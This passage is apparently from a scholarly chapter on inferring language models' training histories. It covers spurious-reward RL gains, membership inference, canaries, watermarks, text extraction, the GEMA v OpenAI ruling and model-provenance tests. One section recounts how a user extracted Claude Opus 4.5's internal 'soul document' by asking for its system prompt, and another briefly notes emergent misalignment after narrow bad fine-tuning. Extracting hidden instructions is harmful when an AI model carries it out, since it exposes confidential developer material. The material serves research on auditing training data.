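In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rejected both clipping and leaked problems as sufficient explanations. In their training runs, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of Qwen's tokens, and the model often improved more without it. Lambert, however, reports that Shao's team ran the same comparison and found support for the clipping explanation.

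Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected damage is c(G − c)/G. With 16 answers, it is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the expected damage equals the total benefit that correct rewards would have provided, so it cancels that benefit whatever the model's strength. The smaller damage may explain why training disturbs strong models less, but not why it improves them.

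Chen and colleagues' evidence that leaked test problems don't explain the gains is also incomplete. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. But they acknowledge that both the base Llama model and R1 showed signs of having been trained on the test problems.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided this difficulty by using newly generated problems and the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. They compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers.

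| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

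The answers and rewards were identical within each pair, so only the checkpoints' earlier training can explain why one gained more than the other. But the best scores exaggerate the effect. One run reached 80 per cent, while the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points.

Mao and colleagues even replaced the problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step, a later mid-training checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23 per cent. The model can't have learned any maths from the problems in the successful runs, because they contained only random tokens. The instruction seems to have prompted the model to produce the kind of working it had learned earlier, and some sequences of random rewards happened to reinforce it.

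*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the dispute unresolved, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. Leaked problems probably account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, since it could recite many of them, but they can't explain OLMo's gains on new problems. All the proposed explanations still rely on something the model learned before the random rewards began, whether answers, a habit of writing code or a more general skill. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers routinely include a run with uninformative rewards as a control. Without one, they may credit their reward with an improvement that almost any reward would have produced.

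### Wrong data, wrong stage, wrong objective

The mistaken inferences in these experiments go wrong about different parts of the training history.

| Observation | Obvious explanation | What the experiments found | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes a passage exactly | It trained on an exact copy | Near copies, fragments or a simple pattern can be enough | Wrong data |
| A model prefers cats | It trained on text about cats | It trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love cats | Wrong data |
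| A model's maths improves during reinforcement learning | The rewards taught it maths | Random rewards brought out what it had learned earlier | Wrong stage |
| A model gives harmful answers on many subjects | Its developer trained it to be harmful | Its developer trained it on a narrow set of bad examples | Wrong objective |

Each error would also lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Deleting every mention of cats, for example, would leave the number sequences in the data.

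We can't estimate from these experiments how often such errors occur, because researchers designed or selected the experiments to show that the errors are possible. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the passages that models could complete were usually in the training data in some form. A single case can also involve more than one error. Someone who blames emergent misalignment on a malicious developer is wrong about the objective. Blaming it entirely on the insecure code may also be partly wrong about the stage, since Zhang and colleagues could partly predict from the earlier model which questions the later one would answer badly.

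## Showing that a text was in the training data

An investigator can avoid such errors by looking for evidence that only one training history is likely to leave. Geologists and palaeontologists have a similar task, since they can't rerun the past either. The philosopher of science Carol Cleland argues that they propose several explanations for what they find, then search for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others.

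One of her examples is the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported unusually high levels of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites, so they proposed that a huge meteorite had struck the Earth. But volcanoes might have brought the iridium up from deep underground. Geologists then found quartz grains in the same layer with fractures that form under the sudden, extreme pressure of an impact and that volcanic eruptions are not known to produce. The quartz was therefore much clearer evidence of an impact than the iridium.

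Cleland is fairly optimistic about finding such traces, because a past event usually leaves many and a few are enough to show that it happened. This may not be true of language models. Training on one document changes many weights, but in the OLMo 2 experiment a single exposure rarely changed the model's behaviour enough for anyone to identify the document.

### What makes a good trace

Suppose a museum publishes its catalogue online, and a model given the description of a blue teapot completes it with the correct inventory number, 7Q-48813-KD. The number is arbitrary, so a model couldn't work it out from general knowledge about teapots. It is also specific to the catalogue, so the model is unlikely to have learned it elsewhere. A model that had never trained on the catalogue would therefore be very unlikely to produce the number. A model that had trained on it may still remember the number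 after later training.

Most facts a model can state are weak evidence that a particular text was in its training data, because the model could have guessed them or learned them elsewhere. If a catalogue dates a teapot to 1780, a model might guess the year correctly from the description. A famous line of poetry is much harder to guess, but it appears on thousands of web pages, so reciting it doesn't show which of them the developer used.

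It is often hard to show that a model would be unlikely to behave the same way had it not been trained on the suspected text, because nobody has trained a version of the model without that text.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data, even if the model can't recite it. In the simplest version, the investigator measures the model's loss on the text (the average negative log probability of its tokens), which is low when the model predicts the text well. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the investigator concludes the model trained on the text.

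Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them. A standard legal disclaimer might have a loss of 1.2 in such a model, while a page of chemistry notes might have a loss of 3.5 in a model that was trained on it. A test that classifies texts with a loss below 2 as training data would get both wrong.

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes several corrections to the loss. One subtracts a second model's loss on the same text. Another divides the loss by the text's compressed size, since repetitive texts compress well and are also easy to predict. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, because a text the model hasn't seen is likely to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities.

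The most accurate tests use reference models, which the investigator trains on similar data without the text in question. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, explain how the standard version works. Each model gets a score for the text, which is higher when the model predicts it more confidently. If the reference models' scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the suspect model's score is s, the investigator calculates:

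Λ = 1 − Φ((s − μ)/σ)

Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. If models that had not trained on the text have a mean score μ of 1.0 and a standard deviation σ of 0.2, a suspect model with a score s of 1.6 is three standard deviations above the mean. Only about 0.13 per cent of those models, or 1 − Φ(3), would score that high.

This can take tens or hundreds of reference models, which is far too expensive when the suspect model is a large chatbot. Rita and colleagues instead measure the suspect model's scores on similar examples that it didn't train on. They have tested this only on image classifiers, and a comparison image's score also rises if the image is too similar to one the model memorised.

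In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) based an objection to membership tests on a similar effect. They imagine a trial in which an auditor uses such a test to accuse a developer of training a model on private images. The developer responds with similar images that were certainly not in the training data, and the test flags many of those as well. In their experiments, the false positive rate on such images was up to several thousand times the rate for the whole dataset. They concluded that the tests can identify a group of similar items that a model has memorised, but not which items in the group it was trained on.

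Rezaei and Liu compare showing that a text was in the training data with matching a bullet to a gun. In studies where the correct gun was always among the options, examiners made false matches 0.02 per cent of the time. When the correct gun could be missing, the rate was 1.5 per cent. A newspaper testing whether a model was trained on its report of an earthquake has the same problem if the developer may have used another newspaper's report of that earthquake instead.

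### Why the false positive rate is unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a better test could not prove an accusation against the developer of a large commercial model. The accuser has to show that the test has a low false positive rate, and there is no way to measure that rate.

To define this rate, they imagine that a developer has collected a dataset containing the text and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it. The false positive rate is then:

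FPR = Pr(the test reports that the model trained on the text | training without the text)

This probability is taken over the different models that training without the text could have produced. To estimate it directly, the accuser would have to train many such models and count how often the test gave the wrong answer. But the accuser could not afford the training runs, and doesn't know what else was in the dataset or exactly how the developer trained the model.

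Researchers often estimate a test's false positive rate by applying it to other texts that the model didn't train on and counting the errors. This keeps the model fixed and varies the text, but the false positive rate for a particular text depends on how the test's result would vary across training runs without that text. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose that half of all training runs without a certain article would produce a model with a loss of 0 on it, and the other half a loss of 1, while every other unseen article always has a loss of 1. A test that reports training whenever the loss is below 0.5 never makes a mistake on the other articles, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, even though it is 50 per cent for the article in question.

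### Later articles and unpublished drafts

The choice of comparison texts can also skew the result. A newspaper that suspects a developer of training a model on its 2016 articles could check whether the model predicts them better than articles published after the model's cutoff date, when the developer stopped collecting data. But the later articles mention people and events that are new to the model, so it may predict them less well even if it trained on neither group.

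Matthieu Meeus and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff. For the model OpenLLaMA, they used research papers posted within a month of February 2023, and simple classifiers couldn't tell the earlier papers from the later ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that this reduces the difference between the groups, but it doesn't help someone whose text is several years older. The stated cutoff may also be inaccurate, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data may be more recent than its official cutoff. If the developer downloaded the website hosting the papers a year before the cutoff, none of the tested papers would be in the data, even if many older ones were.

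Pratyush Maini and colleagues suggested comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts. The published version is usually more polished, which could make it easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues think a bigger problem is that publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and could as easily have picked Leo Osborne, and a developer removed every passage of the Harry Potter books from a model's training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan sites about the books. A fair comparison would require a version of the internet in which people had written about Leo Osborne instead.

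This also weakens evidence based on summaries. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have learned to do so from web pages about them.

### Recent results on large models

Researchers often report the accuracy of a membership test as an AUROC. This is the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen text from the training data higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

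Yin and colleagues developed a method, ADRA+, that requires access to the model's weights. They give the model the beginning of each candidate text and train it further, with rewards for continuations that resemble the real one. Texts from the original training data should become easier to reconstruct. They compared ADRA+ with four tests based on the loss:

| Texts from the training data | Comparison texts | Best loss-based test | ADRA+ |
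|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Versions from after a cutoff date, chosen to be similar | 50.6% | 60.6% |
| Extracts from books | Later books | 63.3% | 78.4% |
| Research papers | Later papers | 71.1% | 92.4% |

Zhang and colleagues' objection about dates applies to the comparisons with later books and papers, which produced the highest scores. On the Wikipedia articles, where Yin and colleagues used a test set designed to reduce such differences, the loss-based tests did no better than guessing, and ADRA+ would put a pair in the wrong order about four times in ten. ADRA+ also scored 90.3 per cent on the research papers after Yin and colleagues had another model paraphrase them all, so it seems to depend largely on what the papers were about. That could reflect either training on the papers or their dates.

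Banaei and colleagues avoided the problem with dates in the OLMo 2 experiment by choosing at random which documents to include, so a poor comparison is unlikely to explain their weak results.

### Deriving an exact limit on false positives

Random selection can also solve the problem of the unknown false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. Once a model is released, the newspaper measures the model's loss on the real identifier and on all the alternatives it could have drawn. It concludes that the model trained on the real identifier if that identifier's loss is among the k lowest.

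Call the set of possible identifiers X and the number of them |X|. Suppose the model didn't train on the real identifier, and the choice of identifier had no other effect on its training. The newspaper could then have drawn any other identifier and the model would have been the same. That model ranks the identifiers in some order, and at most k of them can be in the first k places. Since the newspaper drew its identifier uniformly at random, the chance that it drew one of those k is at most k/|X|. The same is true of every model that the training could have produced, so it is also true on average:

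FPR ≤ k/|X|

There are a billion nine-digit identifiers, counting those that begin with zero. If the real one ranks first, the bound is one in a billion. If it is in the top thousand, the bound is a thousand in a billion, or one in a million.

The newspaper doesn't need to train any reference models or know what else was in the data. It doesn't matter if the model strongly favours numbers like 123-456-789, because the newspaper was no more likely to draw those than any other numbers.

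Scoring a billion identifiers may be impractical. The newspaper could instead draw 999 alternatives at random and check whether the real identifier scores higher than all of them, which would happen by chance at most one time in 1,000. It also has to allow for repeated attempts. If it tests 1,000 articles and looks for any whose real identifier ranks in the top thousand out of a billion, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 1,000 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 1,000.

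The bound is the probability that the identifier would rank this high if the model had not trained on it. The probability that the model did train on it also depends on the prior, by Bayes' theorem. The bound doesn't measure how often the test detects real use. A model that trained on an identifier once may still rank it near the middle, so a poor rank is little evidence that the article was absent from the training data.

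### Canaries

A random string placed in data for this purpose is called a canary. The bound assumes that the owner chooses the canary uniformly at random from the set, and that the choice doesn't affect anything else the developer collects. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where browsers don't display it. Readers will not quote a string they never see, so copies should not appear on other sites the way Harry Potter passages appear on fan sites.

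Other websites may still copy the whole page, including its code. A high rank would then show that the canary reached the training data, but not that the developer took it from the original website. The owner also needs to prove that they chose the canary at random before training, for example by depositing a sealed record with a third party. Otherwise, the developer could argue that the owner tried many strings and picked one that happened to rank high.

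Canaries do not help with articles that a developer collected before the owner added the canaries. A developer's software may also remove hidden text while keeping the article, which would make the canary useless even if no one meant to evade it. The ranking test also requires access to the model's token probabilities.

### Watermarks

Watermarking spreads a random signal through the wording of a text. The owner uses a secret random seed to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and a language model then writes or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green tokens. Readers shouldn't notice, but a model that trains on enough of this text may learn the same preference. The owner tests for this by counting the green tokens in the suspect model's output.

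In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green tokens where ordinary writing would contain about 9. The probability of this by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. A preference acquired in training will usually be weaker, so the owner may need much more output to detect it. If half the vocabulary is green and the suspect model produces 10,000 tokens, we would expect 5,000 green ones, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,250 would be five standard deviations above that, and the probability of a count at least that high by chance is about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

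This calculation assumes that the seed is unrelated to the suspect model and that the tokens are independent, so a phrase the model repeats 100 times should count only once. The prompts also must not contain watermarked text, since the model could copy its wording.

Zhang and colleagues report detecting watermarks with high confidence when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carries them. That share could be realistic for a small fine-tuning dataset. But 5 per cent of the K2 Team's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens would be about 755 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has published. Authors may also object to a language model rewording their work.

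### Getting the model to recite the text

Someone whose text has already been published without a canary or a watermark can still try to extract it by finding a prompt that makes the model recite it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test, with an approximate bound:

FPR ≲ |P|/|U|

|P| is the number of prompts the investigator tries, and |U| is the number of plausible outputs. If all the outputs were equally likely for a model that hadn't trained on the text, each prompt would have a 1/|U| chance of producing it.

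A model that reproduces a text was probably trained on it if the text is hard to guess and wasn't in the prompt. Almost any model will continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", and a model asked to repeat a string can copy it from the prompt. But when ChatGPT received the opening of a New York Times article about bounties on coalition troops in Afghanistan, it continued with the article's exact words, although the sentence could have ended in many other ways. Researchers therefore look for long, unpredictable passages and use prompts that are short or unrelated to the passage.

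Real continuations are not equally likely, so the bound is only a rough guide. Suppose a model that was not trained on the text would get each next token right with probability 0.5, whatever came before. It would complete 50 tokens correctly with probability 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. If the passage is formulaic and the probability is 0.9 per token, the probability of completing all 50 rises to about 0.5 per cent, and someone who tried 200 such passages could expect about one exact completion by chance.

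Extraction is much more convincing than a low loss, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies using these precautions reported no false positives. However, their objection to using drafts applies here too, because other documents quote a well-known article and a model can learn a passage from partial copies, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Extracting a canary that nobody quotes is better evidence of where the text came from.

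### Claude's "soul document"

In late 2025, Richard Weiss recovered a text from Claude Opus 4.5 without the original to compare it with. On the day Anthropic released the model, he asked it for its system prompt, the provider's hidden instructions. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes his account. Weiss was used to Claude models inventing parts of their system prompts, but this one repeatedly included a section called "soul_overview". He regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark. The full text he recovered was about 14,000 tokens long and described the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

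The obvious alternative explanation was that the model had hallucinated the document. Ten nearly identical answers are weaker evidence against this than they seem, because a model that nearly always chooses the most probable token can repeat invented text as consistently as memorised text.

Weiss had better evidence from other comparisons. Another user had extracted the text from a different starting context, and some sections matched his word for word. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* reports that Reddit users also obtained identical passages. Weiss then gave the model the apparent end of the document and asked for 20 short continuations, which did not agree with one another. We would expect this if the model had memorised a document that ended there. If it had been inventing the text consistently, it is unclear why it would stop doing so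 at that point. Weiss said he still couldn't rule out a "consistent hallucination", but that it seemed less likely.

The model might instead have been reading the text from its system prompt. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* reports that Weiss believed the text was stored in the weights. The length of the text supports him, since it ran to 14,000 tokens and the system prompt that Anthropic published for Opus 4.5 had fewer than 3,500, by Willison's later comparison. Weiss also used Anthropic's API, where customers normally write the system prompt themselves. An outsider can't completely rule out unpublished instructions, but there was no sign of any.

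Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, which means training on examples. She added that the extracted versions were not always accurate but most were faithful to the original. She also provided information that Weiss couldn't get from the model's behaviour. He had said he couldn't tell whether the base model had seen the text, because he only had access to the finished model.

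Anthropic published a longer version on 21 January 2026 as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens. Both versions describe Anthropic's "peculiar position" and its "calculated bet" on developing a technology it considers dangerous, but the surrounding sentences differ, so the published version can't be used to confirm every word of the extracted one. For instance, the extracted version gives Anthropic's mission as "to develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable", but the wording in the constitution is different. Weiss had noticed that the model's completions varied after "develop", so this is one of the less certain parts of his text.

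Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create synthetic data and to rank responses. Ranking responses could teach a model to follow a document without showing it the text, but this would not explain how a model could recite long passages almost word for word. The document was not public when Anthropic trained Opus 4.5, so the model could not have pieced it together from quotations on the web, as it might have done with a famous book.

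### GEMA v OpenAI

Courts have also considered what a recited text shows about a model. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests, such as one for the chorus of a named song. Such a request contains none of the lyrics except perhaps the title, so the model could not have copied them from the prompt.

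Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* and Klos's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (2025) both report that the parties agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the court didn't have to infer this from the models' outputs. The parties disagreed about whether the models had memorised the lyrics and whether that counted as copying them. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that the court compared the lyrics with the outputs and ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex. The court decided that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, and that how the models stored them didn't matter.

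If a developer denied using the lyrics, the same comparison would be strong evidence of training, because chance would still be a very poor explanation. The comparison wouldn't show which website the lyrics came from.

Taylor Wessing contrasts the ruling with *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case in California about authors' books that Meta had used to train its Llama models. An expert who tried to extract the books couldn't get any model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from them. Failing to extract a text is therefore poor evidence that a developer didn't use it, particularly since Meta had trained its models not to recite certain material.

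OpenAI appealed against the Munich ruling. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports its argument that the court misunderstood how language models work, because they learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that someone could simply retrieve. On 31 July 2026, the same chamber in Munich largely ruled for GEMA in a similar case against Suno, whose software generates songs. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*, published that day, notes that the Suno ruling could still be appealed and that the OpenAI case had no final decision. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the OpenAI case as pending at the Higher Regional Court of Munich.

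## Showing that one model descends from another

A developer may also suspect that a competitor started from its model's weights or trained on its model's outputs. This suspicion often begins when the competitor's model gives the wrong name. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024, and users soon found that it often called itself ChatGPT. EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* describes tests in which V3 claimed to be a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions about DeepSeek's API with instructions for OpenAI's. The full headline of TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* adds "and I think that's all the proof I need".

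### Why a model might give the wrong name

DeepSeek V3 gave inconsistent answers about which model it was. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT* quotes the AI researcher Lucas Beyer, who got "ChatGPT" in five of eight attempts and "DeepSeek-V3" in the other three. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* reports that the model claimed to be based on GPT-4 when he asked "what model are you?", but gave its correct name when he asked "what deepseek model are you?", which already contains part of the name.

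Training on ChatGPT's answers would explain why a model calls itself ChatGPT, but so would training on ordinary web text. A model can get its name only from its training or its instructions. If the web pages it trained on include many copied conversations with ChatGPT, it is likely to continue "I am" with "ChatGPT". DeepSeek's description of its data fits this explanation. In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company wrote that it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books, and that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It denied intentionally adding such answers in the last phase of pretraining. But the statement covers only the base model, and a developer who wanted to train on another model's answers could do so more easily in post-training.

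A contractor might also have used ChatGPT to write sample answers without telling DeepSeek. The provider of an online service might instead be passing questions on to someone else's model, as a user claimed about Reflection 70B. That is easy to rule out for V3 because DeepSeek released the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model.

Wrong names are also common. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. They also collected earlier cases: Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin, and GPT-4 called itself GPT-3. The confused models' outputs differed considerably from those of other models, so Li and colleagues concluded that the cause was hallucination, not copying. That conclusion is too strong, because while different outputs suggest that a model isn't a lightly modified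 copy of another, it could still have trained on several thousand of ChatGPT's answers. "Hallucination" also describes the mistake without explaining why the model produces that particular name.

Naming the right developer is equally poor evidence that a model is original. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, once appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek denied that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and blamed widely used training data. iFlytek had fixed this by the time Li and colleagues ran their tests, but correcting the developer a model names doesn't change where its other behaviour came from.

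### Do similar answers show a common origin?

Comparing many answers should be more informative than asking for a name. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that geneticists use to work out how populations are related. They treat each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. If two models give continuation a to prompt g with probabilities P₁(a|g) and P₂(a|g), their similarity is:

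S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

Each sum runs over all prompts and continuations. S is 1 if the models have the same probabilities and 0 if they never give the same continuation. Suppose one prompt has three possible continuations. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, model B gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and model C gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. A and B have a similarity of 0.98, while A and C have a similarity of 0.38.

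Yax and colleagues use 128 prompts, which are unfinished lines of mathematics or code, and collect 32 answers to each from every model. The prompts must allow for different answers. Almost every model continues "May the force be with" with "you", so that prompt would not help tell models apart. The researchers convert the similarity S between each pair of models into a distance, −log S, and use a standard algorithm to arrange the models in a tree. They applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and the trees grouped most of the known families correctly. For five models from the French company Mistral, the tree's branches matched the models' real family history.

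The algorithm would also draw a tree for models with no common ancestor, so a branch alone is not evidence of descent. The distances between models also helped predict their scores on standard tests, even for families that Yax and colleagues had left out when fitting the predictor. This suggests that similarity partly reflects ability. For example, two models that are good at mathematics may continue a proof in the same way because both continue it correctly.

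*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which similarity leads to the wrong conclusion. The researchers compared several models with Pythia 1.4B, a small public model from the research group EleutherAI. They used a different measure, from Ivica Nikolić and colleagues, which counts how often two models choose the same tokens.

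| Model compared with Pythia 1.4B | Relationship | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned version | Derivative | 0.82 |
| A second Pythia, trained from scratch on the same data without duplicates | Independent | 0.80 |
| Another fine-tuned version | Derivative | 0.77 |
| Ten models from other families | Independent | 0.49–0.65 |

The independent Pythia resembles the original more than a true derivative does. Nikolić and colleagues' test would have classified it as a derivative, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the models are independent. It is misleading here because the test's baseline for independent models comes from other families, which trained on different data.

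### Testing for the parent's training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test relies on the order in which the parent model trained on its data. Developers usually shuffle their data at random first, so independent developers almost never use the same order, even when they train on the same data.

Training a model on a text makes it assign that text a higher probability, and this effect fades as training continues. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes this effect in one model's checkpoints. Potts and his co-authors followed the batches of text used at steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. At step 80,000, the model predicted the batch from step 75,000 best, followed by those from 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It predicted the batch from step 100,000 worst because it had not yet trained on it. A model trained in a different order did not show this pattern.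 The test is named after the palimpsest, a page on which older writing remains faintly visible beneath newer writing.

To run the test, the parent's developer draws a random sample of its training texts and measures the log probability that the suspect model gives each one. As in membership inference, the developer corrects for easy texts by subtracting the log probability that an independent reference model gives them. It then calculates Spearman's rank correlation between these differences and the texts' positions in training. If there are no ties:

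ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of texts, and dᵢ is the gap between text i's rank by position and its rank by adjusted log probability. If the two rankings agree perfectly, ρ is 1, and if they are unrelated it is close to 0. This invented example has five texts:

| Text | Position in training | Suspect model | Reference model | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3.12 | −3.10 | −0.02 | 1 |
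| B | 2 | −1.59 | −1.60 | 0.01 | 3 |
| C | 3 | −2.80 | −2.80 | 0.00 | 2 |
| D | 4 | −0.97 | −1.00 | 0.03 | 4 |
| E | 5 | −2.25 | −2.30 | 0.05 | 5 |

Only B and C are out of order, each by one place, so Σdᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Without the reference model, ρ would be only 0.5, because D is a much easier text than E.

If the suspect model were independent of the parent's training, its probabilities would have been the same whichever order the parent's developer had drawn. All 120 possible orders of the five texts were equally likely, and only five would give a correlation of 0.9 or more: the order that matches perfectly and the four that swap one neighbouring pair. The p-value is therefore 5/120, or about 4 per cent.

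There are too many possible orders of 100,000 texts to list, so the developer can compare the real order with a random sample of reshuffled ones, or use a known formula for how ρ varies by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.02 could easily arise by chance with 1,000 texts (p-value about 0.26), but is very unlikely to with 100,000 (about 10⁻¹⁰).

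Similar training data can't distort this test as it distorted the comparison of outputs. An independent model trained on exactly the same texts would favour the ones that came late in another model's random training order only by chance. As with canaries, a random choice made before the test limits false positives.

### Results on known derivatives

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They report p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases, though their detailed results appear to show seven exceptions. In a control group of six models that had not been trained in the order being tested, every p-value was above 0.1.

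Four of the exceptions were versions of small Pythia models. The test found little or no evidence of descent in three of them, with p-values from 0.03 to 0.64, and these three had become much worse at predicting the original training text. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that escaping the test meant degrading the model. But someone who only wants a model for financial reports might not mind if it gets worse at predicting other text.

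The effect of the training order can still be detected after a great deal of further training. One OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens in a new order, and the test still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. The test also revealed a probable mistake in EleutherAI's documentation. EleutherAI had labelled a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters as trained on the deduplicated data, but the model showed no correlation with the order of that data. It did correlate with the order of the original data, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

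A developer that can query the suspect model can test it without seeing its token probabilities, by supplying the first 16 tokens of each text and checking whether the model produces the correct next token. With three million texts and one attempt at each, this test gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for an OLMo model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test of eight million very short texts would have cost about $179 on one of OpenAI's cheaper models in May 2025.

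### When there is only text

Sometimes a developer can't query the suspect model. The developer may have only the posts of a social media account that it believes is running on its model. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two versions of the test for this situation.

The first test counts short runs of tokens that the posts share with each batch of the parent's training data, and checks whether later batches have more matches. It requires no retraining, but Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that it needs several hundred thousand tokens of text. That looks too low, because in their main experiment the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and fell to 0.025 only with 1.28 million.

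For the second version, the developer goes back to a late checkpoint and trains several copies on the remaining data in new random orders. If the posts came from the original model, it should predict them better than the copies do. For example, if the original gives the posts an average log probability of −2.00, and the copies average −2.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the original is three standard deviations above the copies' average. With tiny models trained on children's stories, redoing only the last 2 per cent of training gave p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 640 tokens, the median p-value was about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave p-values of 0.06 or more. With the tiny models, the test stopped working once the suspect model had trained on additional documents equal to 1 per cent of the parent's pretraining data.

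Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle prove in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024) that in some settings no amount of text is enough to identify the model that produced it. Their proof does not rule out either version, because it assumes that the investigator learns which texts a model can produce but not how often it produces them. They also estimate that the number of candidate models doubles about every six months. That growth is a serious obstacle to finding the source of an anonymous text, but a developer who only asks whether its own model produced the text can ignore the other candidates.

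### What the training order leaves open

Running the test requires knowing the parent model's training order, which usually only its developer knows. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could reveal part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check the result. The developer would also have to prove that the order is genuine, because anyone could produce a perfect correlation by sorting texts by the suspect model's probabilities and claiming to have trained on them in that order.

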